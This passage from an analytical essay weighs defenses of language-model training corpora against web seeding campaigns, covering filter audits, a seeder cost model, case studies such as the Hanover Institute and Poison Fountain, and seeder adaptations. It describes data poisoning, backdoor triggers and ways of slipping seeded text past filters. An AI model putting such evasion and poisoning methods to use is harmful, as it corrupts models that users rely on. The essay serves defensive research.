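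A developer can also overestimate its filters by adjusting them until they catch the canaries. Having one team write the canaries and another build the filters helps prevent this, as does keeping some canaries back for a final test. Suppose the filters remove 95 percent of the canaries the second team worked with but only 60 percent of the ones it had never seen. The 60 percent figure is the better estimate for a new campaign, and a seeder who can experiment with the same filters would probably get more than 40 percent of its pages through.

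## Who loses when small, new and little-visited sites count for less

Many of the signals a developer might use count against a site for being new or having few links or readers, and all three are true of plenty of honest sites. Canary documents don't show how much genuine text a pipeline removes along with the seeded text.

Suppose a corpus draws on 10 million small, legitimate hosts and a defense wrongly flags 2 percent of them. Those 200,000 sites would lose weight. VIGINUM counted 193 sites in the Pravda network, so twenty active campaigns of about that size would have about 4,000 hosts. If the defense caught 90 percent of them, or 3,600, it would downweight about 56 legitimate sites for every campaign site, because campaign sites are such a small share of all hosts.

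The defense looks better when the comparison counts pages instead of sites, because campaign sites publish more pages each. If the small sites average 20 pages each and the campaign sites 1,000, the defense downweights 4 million legitimate pages and 3.6 million seeded ones. Some developers would accept that trade, but whether it is worthwhile depends on what the 4 million pages contain and whether anyone else has written the same things.

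A low weight also harms a small site more than a large one. If training uses each page with probability w, a site with n pages disappears from the corpus altogether with probability (1 − w)^n.

| Pages on the site | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% |
| 20 | Practically 0% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 0.003% |

At a weight of 0.1, a publisher with 10,000 pages still has about 1,000 of them in the corpus, while a village museum with five pages will more often than not have none.

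### How to measure the loss

A developer can audit its own defense as follows:

1. Log each host's pages and tokens before and after every step, with the rule responsible for any loss.
2. Draw a sample of flagged hosts and a sample of unflagged ones, taking enough from each language and region to say something about it.
3. Have people who read the language label each host as legitimate, campaign, spam or unclear, without telling them what the defense decided.
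4. Record each host's topic, region, age and type of author.
5. For each group, divide the number of legitimate hosts flagged by the number of legitimate hosts in the group.

Pooling languages can make a defense look harmless even when a small language loses many of its legitimate hosts. Suppose a large language has 200,000 hosts and the defense flags 2,000, half of which reviewers find to be legitimate. A small language has 10,000 hosts and the defense flags 1,000, of which 90 percent are legitimate. If all the unflagged hosts are legitimate, the large language loses 0.5 percent of its legitimate hosts and the small one loses 9 percent. The pooled loss is 0.9 percent.

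Information about authors is the hardest to get. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) takes it from the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. Place names on those pages made it possible to assign a country to 63 percent of the sites, compared with about 10 percent using country domains such as .uk. To estimate a page's age, a developer can use the date the Internet Archive first saved it, though that record is also incomplete.

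### Three early audits

The best-known audits are two to five years old and cover filters for quality and offensive language. None tested a defense against seeding, but they show how a rule that sounds neutral can affect some groups more than others.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4's blocklist, which deleted every page that contained a listed "bad" word. It removed 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. They sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31 percent of these documents were in clusters of largely sexual material, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

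The team also used a model trained on tweets to estimate each document's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Dialect labels learned from tweets must be rough for web pages, but that gap is too large to dismiss. It would also be easy to miss, because African American English made up only 0.07 percent of what remained. By these figures, it accounted for roughly 185,000 of some 30 million deletions, so a random sample of 300 deleted documents would contain about two of them. Step 2 therefore samples each group separately.

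*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested a replica of GPT-3's quality filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The filter is a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary crawled text. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. The separate effects were modest. An entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points below an entirely urban one, and all the factors together explained 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and writing in the first or second person lowered scores by 5 points.

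Gururangan and colleagues then scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets rated high or low for factual accuracy, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. This is the study's most troubling result for a developer worried about seeding.

Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on one random page from each website they studied. The table shows removals by one widely used set of rules, which test features such as length, repetition and symbols.

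| Breakdown | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |
| Type of author | Individuals, 25.9% | Organizations, 28.3% |

Nearly every filter removed more pages by organizations than by individuals, although the team had expected organizations to do better because they can afford editors. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many belonged to shops that mostly list products. So it isn't safe to assume that individuals always lose. A filter based on links or traffic could well reverse this result, because it measures something else.

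Language filters had a clearer regional bias. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove English-language pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained many local names that the filter didn't recognize as English.

### Audits of current filters

Some of these problems have probably persisted. According to Graf and colleagues, Dolma 3's filters still score the language of each page as a whole and drop the page if the estimated probability that it is in English is 0.65 or lower, the same cutoff RefinedWeb used in 2023. However, Dolma 3's topic-specific quality thresholds should reduce the kind of bias Lucy and colleagues found between law and fashion.

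*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for offensive text, including the word list used to filter C4. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The team chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so this figure doesn't estimate the ordinary false positive rate. The annotators also saw single sentences, while these filters often delete whole documents.

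Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates therefore show which filter was responsible more than how often a typical mention is removed. The direction of the difference matches what Dodge and colleagues found for pages mentioning sexual orientation.

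The most useful recent audit for a working developer is in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models. The team read samples of what its filters removed and found specific faults:

- A rule that required several sentences removed 34 percent of a collection of texts with full vowel marks, because classical passages often run on without full stops.
- A list of common words had no vowel marks, so the software failed to recognize those words in marked text and rejected 56 percent of a collection of hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad.
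- A check for text in capitals rejected Arabic paragraphs that contained acronyms such as CNN, at a cost of 22 percent of one news source.
- A bad-word list matched parts of innocent words, such as the word for "customer". Correcting it restored 76 percent of the dialect documents it had removed.

After the team adjusted the rules for each source, it kept more than 99 percent of both the vowel-marked texts and a dialect collection that had previously lost 12 percent. But the team had chosen these collections and largely trusted them. It switched off nine rules for the dialect collection, which would be reckless for unknown hosts in an open crawl. The team's practice of reading the removed text is worth copying, since no aggregate count would have shown the problem with "customer".

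None of these audits broke the losses down by a site's age or number of visitors. Those are the breakdowns a developer most needs before using domain age or traffic to counter seeding campaigns, so it will have to produce them itself.

### One deduplication recipe, two languages

A rule can also affect two languages very differently even when it works as intended. *From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of Armenian news built from 19 outlets. Removing exact copies and near-duplicates eliminated 22.4 percent of the documents, or 1.3 million of 5.8 million. The same process removed only 0.9 percent of a Russian collection from the same crawler.

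Arakelyan and colleagues attribute the difference to the Armenian news ecosystem, and the evidence supports them. A second deduplication program with similar settings flagged 23.5 percent of the same Armenian documents, so a software fault is unlikely. But the comparison involves only one collection per language, and another Russian collection could contain far more reprints.

Deduplication keeps one copy of each text, so the corpus did not lose 22.4 percent of its information. The outlets that lose are those whose copies the software discards. If a pipeline always keeps the copy from the highest-ranked site, a small paper can lose a story it reported first.

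The danger is greater when a developer treats copying as evidence of a campaign. A developer that finds that about 1 percent of Russian news articles are copies might decide to investigate any group of outlets above 5 percent, which would include much of the Armenian press. A reviewer who knows Armenian media could quickly dismiss the alarm, but an automatic penalty would reduce the weight of most of the country's news.

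### Do small sites matter to a model?

Developers arguably lose little when small sites count for less, because they already discard most of what they crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reproduced RefinedWeb's rules and kept only 13 percent of the tokens, and corpora filtered this way have produced good models. Losing another 200,000 small sites would be minor by comparison. I think this argument is largely sound for English text on well-covered subjects.

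The argument is weaker elsewhere. The same paper found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, which suggests that keeping a doubtful but honest site does little harm. In the WebGraphMix experiments, training on text from the least connected hosts also improved models' factual knowledge. Ostendorff found almost no relationship, across 5.7 million hosts, between the share of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched and the share of good pages among them. The median share of good pages was 20 percent on the least fully crawled hosts and 4 percent on those crawled almost completely. This is not a direct test of small sites, because large hosts can be incompletely crawled too, but it shows that heavy crawling is a poor sign of quality.

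The loss is easier to see in smaller languages. Arakelyan and colleagues trained one model on text from 19 Armenian-language news outlets and another on the Armenian part of CulturaX, which comes from the general web. The news model was about 10 percent better at predicting unseen news but 11 percent worse on general sentences that overlapped with neither corpus. Training on both gave the best average result, so the established outlets could not replace the rest of the Armenian web.

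Strict filtering can also leave too little text to train on. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping the best 10 percent of Arabic pages meant repeating them ten times to fill the training run, while other languages needed at most two passes.

People who ask about a village's history or a regional dialect would get worse answers, and much of this damage would not show up in average benchmark scores. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would not mind being left out, since they never consented to the use of their work.

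### How a defense can enlarge the seeded share

On a topic with little text, removing genuine pages can leave a campaign with a larger share than it had before. If a defense removes a fraction d of the seeded pages on a topic and a fraction f of the genuine ones, the ratio of seeded to genuine text changes as follows:

ratio after = ratio before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The seeded share therefore rises whenever f is larger than d. Suppose a corpus has 70 genuine and 30 seeded pages about a mining dispute in a remote district, and most of the genuine pages come from residents' own sites.

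| Defense | Genuine pages left | Seeded pages left | Seeded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Finds the campaign through shared accounts (d = 90%, f = 2%) | 69 | 3 | 4% |
| Removes new, little-linked hosts; campaign uses new domains (d = 90%, f = 60%) | 28 | 3 | 10% |
| The same, but campaign uses older domains (d = 20%, f = 60%) | 28 | 24 | 46% |

In the last row, the developer would have done better to do nothing. In the third row, the seeded share falls, but the training data also loses 42 of the 70 genuine pages, so the model may learn little about the dispute.

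A defense that wrongly removes only 2 percent of all legitimate pages can still remove 60 percent of those on one subject, if the people who know the subject publish on the kind of site it penalizes. The audit should therefore include a few dozen topics with few pages, and reviewers should label every page on them so that the developer can compare d and f directly. Where f is higher than d, the developer should suspend the penalty for that topic and rely on evidence that ties sites to an operator.

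### Giving weight back

No study cited here has tested the remedies below against a real campaign, and each of them gives seeders something too.

The developer can set a separate threshold for each language by labeling perhaps 1,000 legitimate hosts and choosing the threshold at which the defense flags 1 percent of them. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate would probably lie between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. Even if this rate is the same in every language, the detection rate will differ. In a language where honest outlets copy each other as much as Armenian ones do, a threshold that spares them will also miss more campaigns that rely on copying. For such a language, it makes sense to replace copying with another signal, such as hidden ownership.

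A developer could give the first ten pages from every host full weight and apply the penalty only to the rest. The five-page museum would lose nothing. But a campaign with 200 hosts could get 2,000 pages in at full weight, eight times the number needed for the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Hosts should share a single ten-page allowance once there is good evidence that they have the same operator.

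Dodge and colleagues recommended giving outsiders a way to report problems with a corpus. If 1 percent of the 200,000 wrongly flagged owners appealed and each case took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 500 hours, which is manageable for a large company. The other 99 percent would get no help, and most owners would never learn that their site had been given less weight. After a successful appeal, the developer should therefore check the rule that flagged the site and every similar site it affected. Correcting one faulty word list, as the Jais team did, can restore thousands of documents whose authors never complained.

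Libraries, universities, press associations and hobby federations could vouch for small sites they know to be genuine. This would help new sites that nobody links to yet, and sites in languages the developer's staff can't read. Each organization would need a limit on how many sites it could vouch for, and would lose the privilege if several of those sites turned out to belong to a campaign. Vouching works worst for people without connections. A dissident who runs an anonymous site under a repressive government can't ask the national library to vouch for it, so the developer should never count the lack of an endorsement against a site.

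## What seeders and defenders pay, and how seeders adapt

A defense that reduces legitimate sites' influence is worth using only if it makes seeding considerably harder. One rough measure of difficulty is the price of getting a single document into the corpus.

### A cost model

Suppose a seeder publishes n documents. Each costs w to write and a to place, and the network's domains and accounts cost D in total. Each document has inclusion probability p if the developer doesn't notice the network, and the developer finds and removes the whole network before training with probability q. On average n × p × (1 − q) documents survive, so

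cost per surviving document = (w + a + D/n) / (p × (1 − q))

The table uses round, assumed prices: one cent to generate an article or comment, $20 for a new domain with a year's hosting, $500 for an established domain, 4 cents to find a comment section and post in it, and $200 for a sponsored article. Real prices vary widely. The 4 percent inclusion probability for comments follows from Graf and colleagues' HalfLife figures, and the other inclusion probabilities are guesses. The table also assumes that each domain carries 1,000 articles and that nobody finds the network.

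| | New sites | Bought domains | Comments | Sponsored articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, per document | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Placement, per document | $0 | $0 | $0.04 | $200 |
| Domains, per document | $0.02 | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Inclusion probability | 1% | 5% | 4% | 10% |
| Cost per surviving document | $3 | $10 | $1.25 | $2,000 |
| Cost of 250 surviving documents | $750 | $2,550 | $310 | $500,000 |

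Writing used to be the expensive part of seeding. Paying a human writer $50 an article would raise the price of seeding on new sites from $3 to about $5,000. Now that a model can write the articles, free text would lower the price only to $2, because the seeder still has to pay for domains. Sponsored articles cost more, since the seeder pays a site owner for each one, but they may still be worth buying because a developer is likely to sample a reputable host more often.

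Buying domains can be far cheaper when their content doesn't have to pass a filter. Zhang and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' finding that about $60 spent on expired domains could have poisoned 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million images. That is 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. The dataset was a list of web addresses, so a domain's new owner could swap an image after the dataset's makers had selected it. A text corpus stores the text itself, so a new owner's pages have to pass the whole pipeline.

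### What each defense adds to the price

Starting from $3 per surviving document on new sites, the defenses described so far would have roughly these effects:

| Defense | What changes | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling weight of 0.1 | p falls to a tenth | $30 |
| Rewriting all pages, against a false claim | p falls by a third | $4.60 |
| Rewriting all pages, against a backdoor that uses random characters | p falls to about an eightieth | $250 |
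| Finding half of all networks in time | q rises to 50% | $6 |
| Finding nine tenths of all networks in time | q rises to 90% | $30 |

These figures hold only if the seeder stays with new sites. If a penalty on new domains pushes their price to $30, the seeder can switch to established domains at $10 or comments at $1.25. Developers should therefore defend against the cheapest open route first. If they handled comments separately, so that extraction removed 90 percent of them, the price of comments would rise to $12.50. Comments are short and can't do everything an article can, so they aren't a perfect substitute.

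If the developer caps each operator at 50 documents, the seeder can still fill that quota at $3 each, using five domains. Getting 1,000 documents in would take 20 networks that the developer can't link to one another. If keeping each network separate cost another $1,000, the price would rise to $23 per document.

Defenses that reduce p multiply the effect of defenses that raise q. A weight of 0.1 and a 90 percent chance of finding the network would raise the price to $300 per document, or $75,000 for 250 documents. That would put off most hobbyists and many marketing firms, but a government could easily afford it.

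### What stopped spammers

Spam research shows that commercial margins can be so thin that a small rise in costs would end the business. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and redirected the links in its spam to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. About 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases, worth roughly $2,700. At the going rate of a bit under $80 per million, sending the emails would have cost more than $25,000. The team suspected that the network's owners were sending the spam for their own business, because hardly anyone paying that rate could have made money.

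In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that was hardest to replace. They followed spam links to the shops behind them and bought goods to see which banks processed the payments. Three banks handled 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Spammers could replace a domain in minutes, but finding another willing bank was slow and expensive, so putting pressure on banks seemed likely to hurt spammers much more than taking down websites.

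A marketing firm that seeds text for clients has a similar weakness, because it needs them to keep paying and will struggle to show them results that depend on a model released months later. A state doesn't have to earn its money back, so higher prices only reduce how many documents it can place. With $15 million, it could place 5 million documents at $3 each, or 50,000 at $300. Fifty thousand documents could still fill many data voids, so limits on one operator's share of a topic matter more against states than price does.

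Developers have no equivalent of the three banks to put pressure on when they defend against seeding. The closest equivalent is probably a site's reputation, because a model can write a thousand articles in an afternoon but can't give a new site five years of history or links from people who found it useful.

### The Hanover Institute

The best-documented state spending on text for chatbots comes from Israel. In August 2026, Politico drew attention to the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank that studies antisemitism. According to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), the institute apparently doesn't exist as a legal entity and has no physical address or named staff. The newspaper counted 124 reports published between 6 and 14 August, 73 of them over two days, with a total of more than 560,000 words. All but one of the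 headlines open with a question that someone might ask a chatbot.

The reports are probably machine-written. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) ran 12 of them through GPTZero, an AI text detector, which flagged 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. A different detector classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written in all three articles tested for 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*.

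A notice at the foot of each page of the site discloses that Piro, a New York media company, distributes the reports for LaPam, Israel's government advertising agency, through the advertising group Havas. But an earlier version of the site said the institute had no external funding. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the firm's job was to put accurate, sourced facts on the record and counter misinformation. Responsible Statecraft notes that some of the reports contradict the Israeli government's positions.

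Piro's contracts total $1 million, but how much of that paid for Hanover is unclear. The larger work order, for $900,000, is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). The order includes $400,000 for video production and mentions neither Hanover nor AI. The Jerusalem Post found a second order, for $100,000, covering research and "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel. The newspaper adds that the filings don't show whether Israel paid the full amounts or whether either order was only for Hanover.

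Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) describes the project as a $100,000 campaign. If the second order paid for only the 124 reports, each cost about $800. Generating the text would have cost a few dollars in total, so nearly all the money must have gone to strategists, editors and the contractors' margins. A defense that adds $20 per domain would barely change the cost of a campaign run this way.

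Some evidence suggests that Hanover affected chatbots that search the web, but none suggests that it affected training. ChatGPT cited the site in Politico's tests. When The Jerusalem Post asked chatbots whether the Israeli army is the world's most moral, Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, while Claude and Gemini didn't cite it. The Guardian found that ChatGPT linked to four Hanover reports but included a warning about a controversy over the institute's funding. At that time, Common Crawl held no pages from the site because its latest crawl had ended before the reports went up.

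An older part of the same effort has reached Common Crawl. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, received $15 million from Havas between October 2025 and March 2026, according to The Guardian. *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Common Crawl captured pages from the firm's ten sites 912 times in the first half of 2026. That is about $16,000 per capture if all the money went into the sites, but it may also have paid for other work. Responsible Statecraft cites a Drop Site investigation as showing that several chatbots were trained on these sites, but a chatbot's answers can't establish this if it can also search the web, because it may have found the content that way.

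Israeli officials doubt that the money was well spent. The Guardian quotes one as saying that Israel "paid a lot of money, but the situation only got worse". Yet the foreign minister had allocated about $666 million to international public diplomacy for 2026 and 2027. A spammer with these results would have gone out of business, but a contractor can keep a government client for longer by reporting how many articles were published or cited, because nobody can easily measure the effect on future models.

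A text comparison would easily catch Hanover. The Guardian found that 88 of the 124 reports cite the same 2022 study of antisemitic Facebook comments, 454 times in all, even in reports about land registration and the blockade of Gaza. The site's registration as a foreign agent is even easier to check, since Piro files copies of the reports with the Justice Department. Developers could read that register at almost no cost, but it only covers campaigns that comply with the law.

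Publicity also seems to have had some effect. According to The Guardian, the site published nothing new between the first press reports and 26 August. The U.S. Department of Justice register lists more than 20 further filings of Piro's materials between 23 August and 4 September, but some or all may be late copies of earlier reports.

### Poison Fountain

Volunteers need revenue even less. Poison Fountain, which launched around the start of 2026, serves faulty text and code to AI crawlers to try to damage the models trained on it. According to Futurism, its members reportedly work for major US AI companies. SC Media explains that the project asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to the faulty material, so taking part costs an owner almost nothing.

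There is plenty of evidence that seeders put in effort, though one person does much of the work. Zhang and colleagues found that the project's developer wrote 53.6 percent of the posts in its Reddit forum. About 40 percent of the threads included a claim that the poison works, and 16 percent expressed doubt.

There is much less evidence that the project has had an effect. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl captured 14 of the project's documents, ten of code and four of text, all from the developer's own server. The one independent deployment that the team identified didn't appear in the archive. Survival rates for the project's text ranged from 0.1 percent in DCLM's pipeline to 50.8 percent in C4's, so even C4 would be expected to keep only about two of the four text documents. The code easily passed a code pipeline, but that pipeline takes its files from public repositories, so someone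 would have to upload the code there first.

AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers fetch, so those crawlers may have collected far more. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the output, so we don't know whether it does any damage. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that posts by a Reddit group with 46,000 followers led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The error, apparently since corrected, was in a search result, so it doesn't show that any model learned the claim.

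### What defenders pay

Compute is a modest cost for a large company. Based on the earlier estimates, grouping the passages of a monthly crawl by meaning would take 2,300 to 58,500 GPU-days, which would cost $110,000 to $2.8 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

Review is expensive if people check sites one at a time. The classifier in the earlier example raised about a million false alarms across 50 million domains. At 15 minutes each and $40 an hour, checking them would cost $10 million. Reviewing groups of ten sites instead would leave about 15,000 groups, a third of which belong to campaigns. At an hour per group, this would cost $600,000. Clustering also lowers the developer's cost relative to the seeder's. Checking a single site costs the developer $10, about half of what the seeder paid to set it up. Spending an hour on a cluster of 200 sites costs the developer $40, or 20 cents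 per site, while the seeder loses $4,000 worth of domains.

Automated reviewers can't yet replace people for every task. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The human annotators agreed with one another at 0.92 on a similar scale.

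Traps also make sites take more requests to crawl. In a test by the same team, a crawler ran out of pages on an ordinary site after 395 requests. On a crawler tarpit of similar design, it made 1,500 requests before its own limit stopped it, with 5,053 addresses still waiting.

Some of the burden of defense falls on people other than AI developers. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day. Owners of wrongly flagged sites lose influence, and that loss never appears in a developer's budget.

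Finding a campaign after training can be the most expensive outcome. Graf and colleagues warn that fixing a poisoned model may require retraining it from scratch. If a training run costs $100 million and there is a 1 percent chance that a campaign will force the developer to repeat it, preventing that would be worth up to $1 million per run. A developer would probably try further training on clean text first, then leave the campaign out of the next model's data. This lowers the expected cost, but users are left with the flawed model in the meantime.

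### How seeders adapt

Seeders can be expected to try the cheapest changes first.

| Adaptation | Signal it weakens | Main cost to the seeder | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting every copy | Shared wording | About a cent per document | Names, claims and timing |
| Generating a new page for every visit | Duplicates | Running the generator | Crawl and server records |
| Separate hosting and accounts | Shared infrastructure | Extra money and constant care for each site | The common story |
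| Buying established domains | Age and links | Hundreds of dollars per site | Signs of a new owner |
| Publishing slowly | Volume and timing | Months of delay | Claims repeated over time |
| Using real researchers or outlets | Most automated signals | Salaries, and people who may talk | Bylines and outside investigations |

Crawl data shows that the second change reduces duplication. One tarpit that Zhang and colleagues traced reuses a small pool of pages, and its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Another generates separate text for each address, and its 511 captures contained 495 distinct documents.

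Any signal near the top of the table will probably stop working soon after seeders learn that it matters. Signals that require time or honest relationships to fake will last longer.

Seeders are also finding faster ways to test whether AI systems will use their pages. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), the team behind Parscale's sites built a fake AI platform and tested whether it would draw on their pages. A simulation like this gives seeders an answer in days, so they don't have to wait for a new model. This one appears to have tested how a chatbot picks sources, so seeders would learn little from it about whether their pages would survive the filters on a training corpus.

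A less certain threat is a campaign split into many small fragments. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Pretraining Seeding(SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training*, suggest that fragments that are each harmless alone could pass filters and together plant a hidden behavior. Their experiment didn't test this, because they fine-tuned six models directly on examples containing a trigger, without placing anything on the web or running it through a filter. Even then, the trigger turned refusal into compliance on only 12 to 24 percent of test prompts. It turned compliance into refusal on 15 to 27 percent, and this was the more common effect in three of the six models. Splitting a message into fragments would also multiply the number of placements a seeder has to make. The proposal is a reason to examine an operator's pages together, but it doesn't yet show that the attack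 works.

### Who gains as both sides' tools get cheaper

Cheaper text no longer helps bulk seeders much, because they already spend most of their money on domains and placement. Developers would benefit considerably from cheaper detection. If compute prices fell by 90%, grouping a whole crawl by meaning would cost between $11,000 and $280,000, and smaller developers could afford it too. Falling costs should therefore help defenders more than operators like the Pravda network.

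Small, careful campaigns probably gain more than they lose. Building a plausible institution with a deep archive once took a research staff years, but Hanover produced something resembling one in nine days. A better-run version would vary its sources, publish over two years and comment on subjects unrelated to its purpose. Nearly all of that is now cheap, though it would still take the two years. Detection tools would have little evidence to use, as with the fake research center that OpenAI exposed.

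Developers with small budgets are also more exposed, since much of the cost of a defense is the same however many users a company serves. Graf and colleagues expect campaigns to be easier in languages with little text online, where fewer documents can make up a large share of the text. Developers who work mainly in those languages are often the least able to pay for the clustering and native-speaking reviewers they would need.

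## Whether to publish the filtering rules

A developer has to decide how much to reveal about its defenses. A seeder who can run the developer's filters can discard drafts that fail before paying to publish anything. But outsiders who can see the filters and the corpus can find seeded text that the developer missed and legitimate sites that it removed by mistake.

### What a seeder gains from the rules

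The earlier cost model, in which each surviving article on a new site cost $3, gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy adds to a seeder's costs. Suppose that every article that fails to survive is removed by filters that score the text. A seeder with a copy of those filters still has to write 100 drafts at one cent each to get one that passes, but pays the two cents for publishing only once, so the cost per surviving article falls to $1.02. For sponsored articles at $200 each, of which 10 percent survive, the cost per surviving article falls from about $2,000 to about $200. Testing drafts in advance therefore saves the most money when placement is expensive.

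These figures probably overstate the gain, because a seeder can't test on their own computers whether a crawler will find the site or whether the developer will notice the network. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run any released filter, and they warn that open-data models give attackers more information to exploit, but they don't measure how much this helps. In their tests, revising comments to suit Dolma 3's filters hardly helped. A seeder who writes the whole page would probably gain more from such revisions, because they control all the text that the filter scores.

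What attackers learn by practicing on a public pipeline may not work on a private one. Poison Fountain's text, for example, survived C4's pipeline far better than DCLM's. A company that keeps its own filters private therefore gets some protection even though similar filters are public.

### Results from adversarial classification

Computer scientists have studied this contest at least since 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modeled it as a game between a classifier and an adversary. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes their model in three steps:

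1. The defender works out the best rule for data that nobody has manipulated.
2. The adversary, who knows that rule, makes the cheapest change to each item that gets it through.
3. The defender works out what those changes would look like and adjusts the rule to catch them.

Suppose a filter passes pages that score at least 0.5, and 1,000 genuine pages and 10 seeded ones normally score just above that threshold. If a seeder improves 200 failing pages just enough to pass, the seeded share of pages just above the threshold rises from 1 to 17 percent. A developer who expects this can send those pages for review.

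The third step works only if the developer knows what each change costs the seeder. The 2021 work calls it unrealistic to assume that each side knows this much about the other. Publishing a pipeline helps the seeder by revealing how the developer filters data, but the developer still has to guess the seeder's costs.

An attacker may not need to see the rules. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, 2010) studies attackers who can submit items to a filter and see which ones it blocks. For a broad class of filters, they can find a version of an item that passes with close to the smallest possible change, without reconstructing the filter. This assumes that the filter stays the same while they test it.

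Email spammers can test a spam filter by sending messages to their own accounts, so hiding its code helps the defender fairly little. Seeders can't test a private training pipeline this way, so keeping the filtering rules secret helps more for a training corpus than for email.

### The Google leak

The largest known leak of this kind of information involved Google Search. *Google Documents Leaked & SEOs Are Making Some Wild Assumptions* (Stox, 2024) reports that in March 2024 a bot posted internal documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it stayed until 7 May. According to ProMarket, a competition policy publication, the documentation described more than 14,000 attributes that Google may use in ranking, but not how much each one counts. Google confirmed that the documents were authentic and warned that some might be outdated or incomplete.

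Search Engine Roundtable noted that one attribute was named "siteAuthority". According to the news site Rappler, the documents also suggested that Google collects data on clicks and on the use of its Chrome browser. Google's representatives had said that neither affects ranking. The documents don't prove those statements false, because an attribute they list may never have affected ranking. But outsiders had little means of checking the statements while the documents were secret.

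Marketers soon drew conclusions from the leaked documents about how to rank higher, and Stox, who works for the search marketing company Ahrefs, warned that many were reading too much into them. None of these accounts measured whether spam ranked better afterwards. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because Google announced its new spam policies in the same month the documents appeared. The leak is therefore poor evidence on whether a developer can safely publish its signals without their weights.

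Filtering rules can leak even if a developer keeps them private. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet that the data-labeling firm Surge AI reportedly made for gig workers helping to fine-tune Claude. It listed websites to use and to avoid, and it was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider asked about it. The spreadsheet was guidance for workers, not a filter for a pretraining corpus, but a developer's list of trusted hosts could leak in the same way.

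### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People often cite this principle against "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a defense works.

The principle suits encryption because the key is short, random and easy to replace. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so knowing the method doesn't help anyone guess the key. If the key leaks, its owners can switch to a new one in seconds.

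A filter's cutoffs and training examples are the nearest thing it has to a cryptographic key, but a seeder can get past the filter without knowing them exactly, because the filter has to pass any text that looks genuine. Replacing a leaked classifier means labeling new examples and running the pipeline again. The new classifier would also have to pass the same genuine text, so a page that got past the first would often get past the second.

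Kerckhoffs's idea is still useful for choosing defenses. A cap on each operator's share of a topic keeps most of its value when seeders know about it, because getting around it means running separate networks. A quality cutoff or a list of banned words keeps much less of its value once seeders know the details. A developer should assume that its rules will leak eventually and put most of its effort into defenses like the cap, which still work after a leak.

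### What outsiders do with an open corpus

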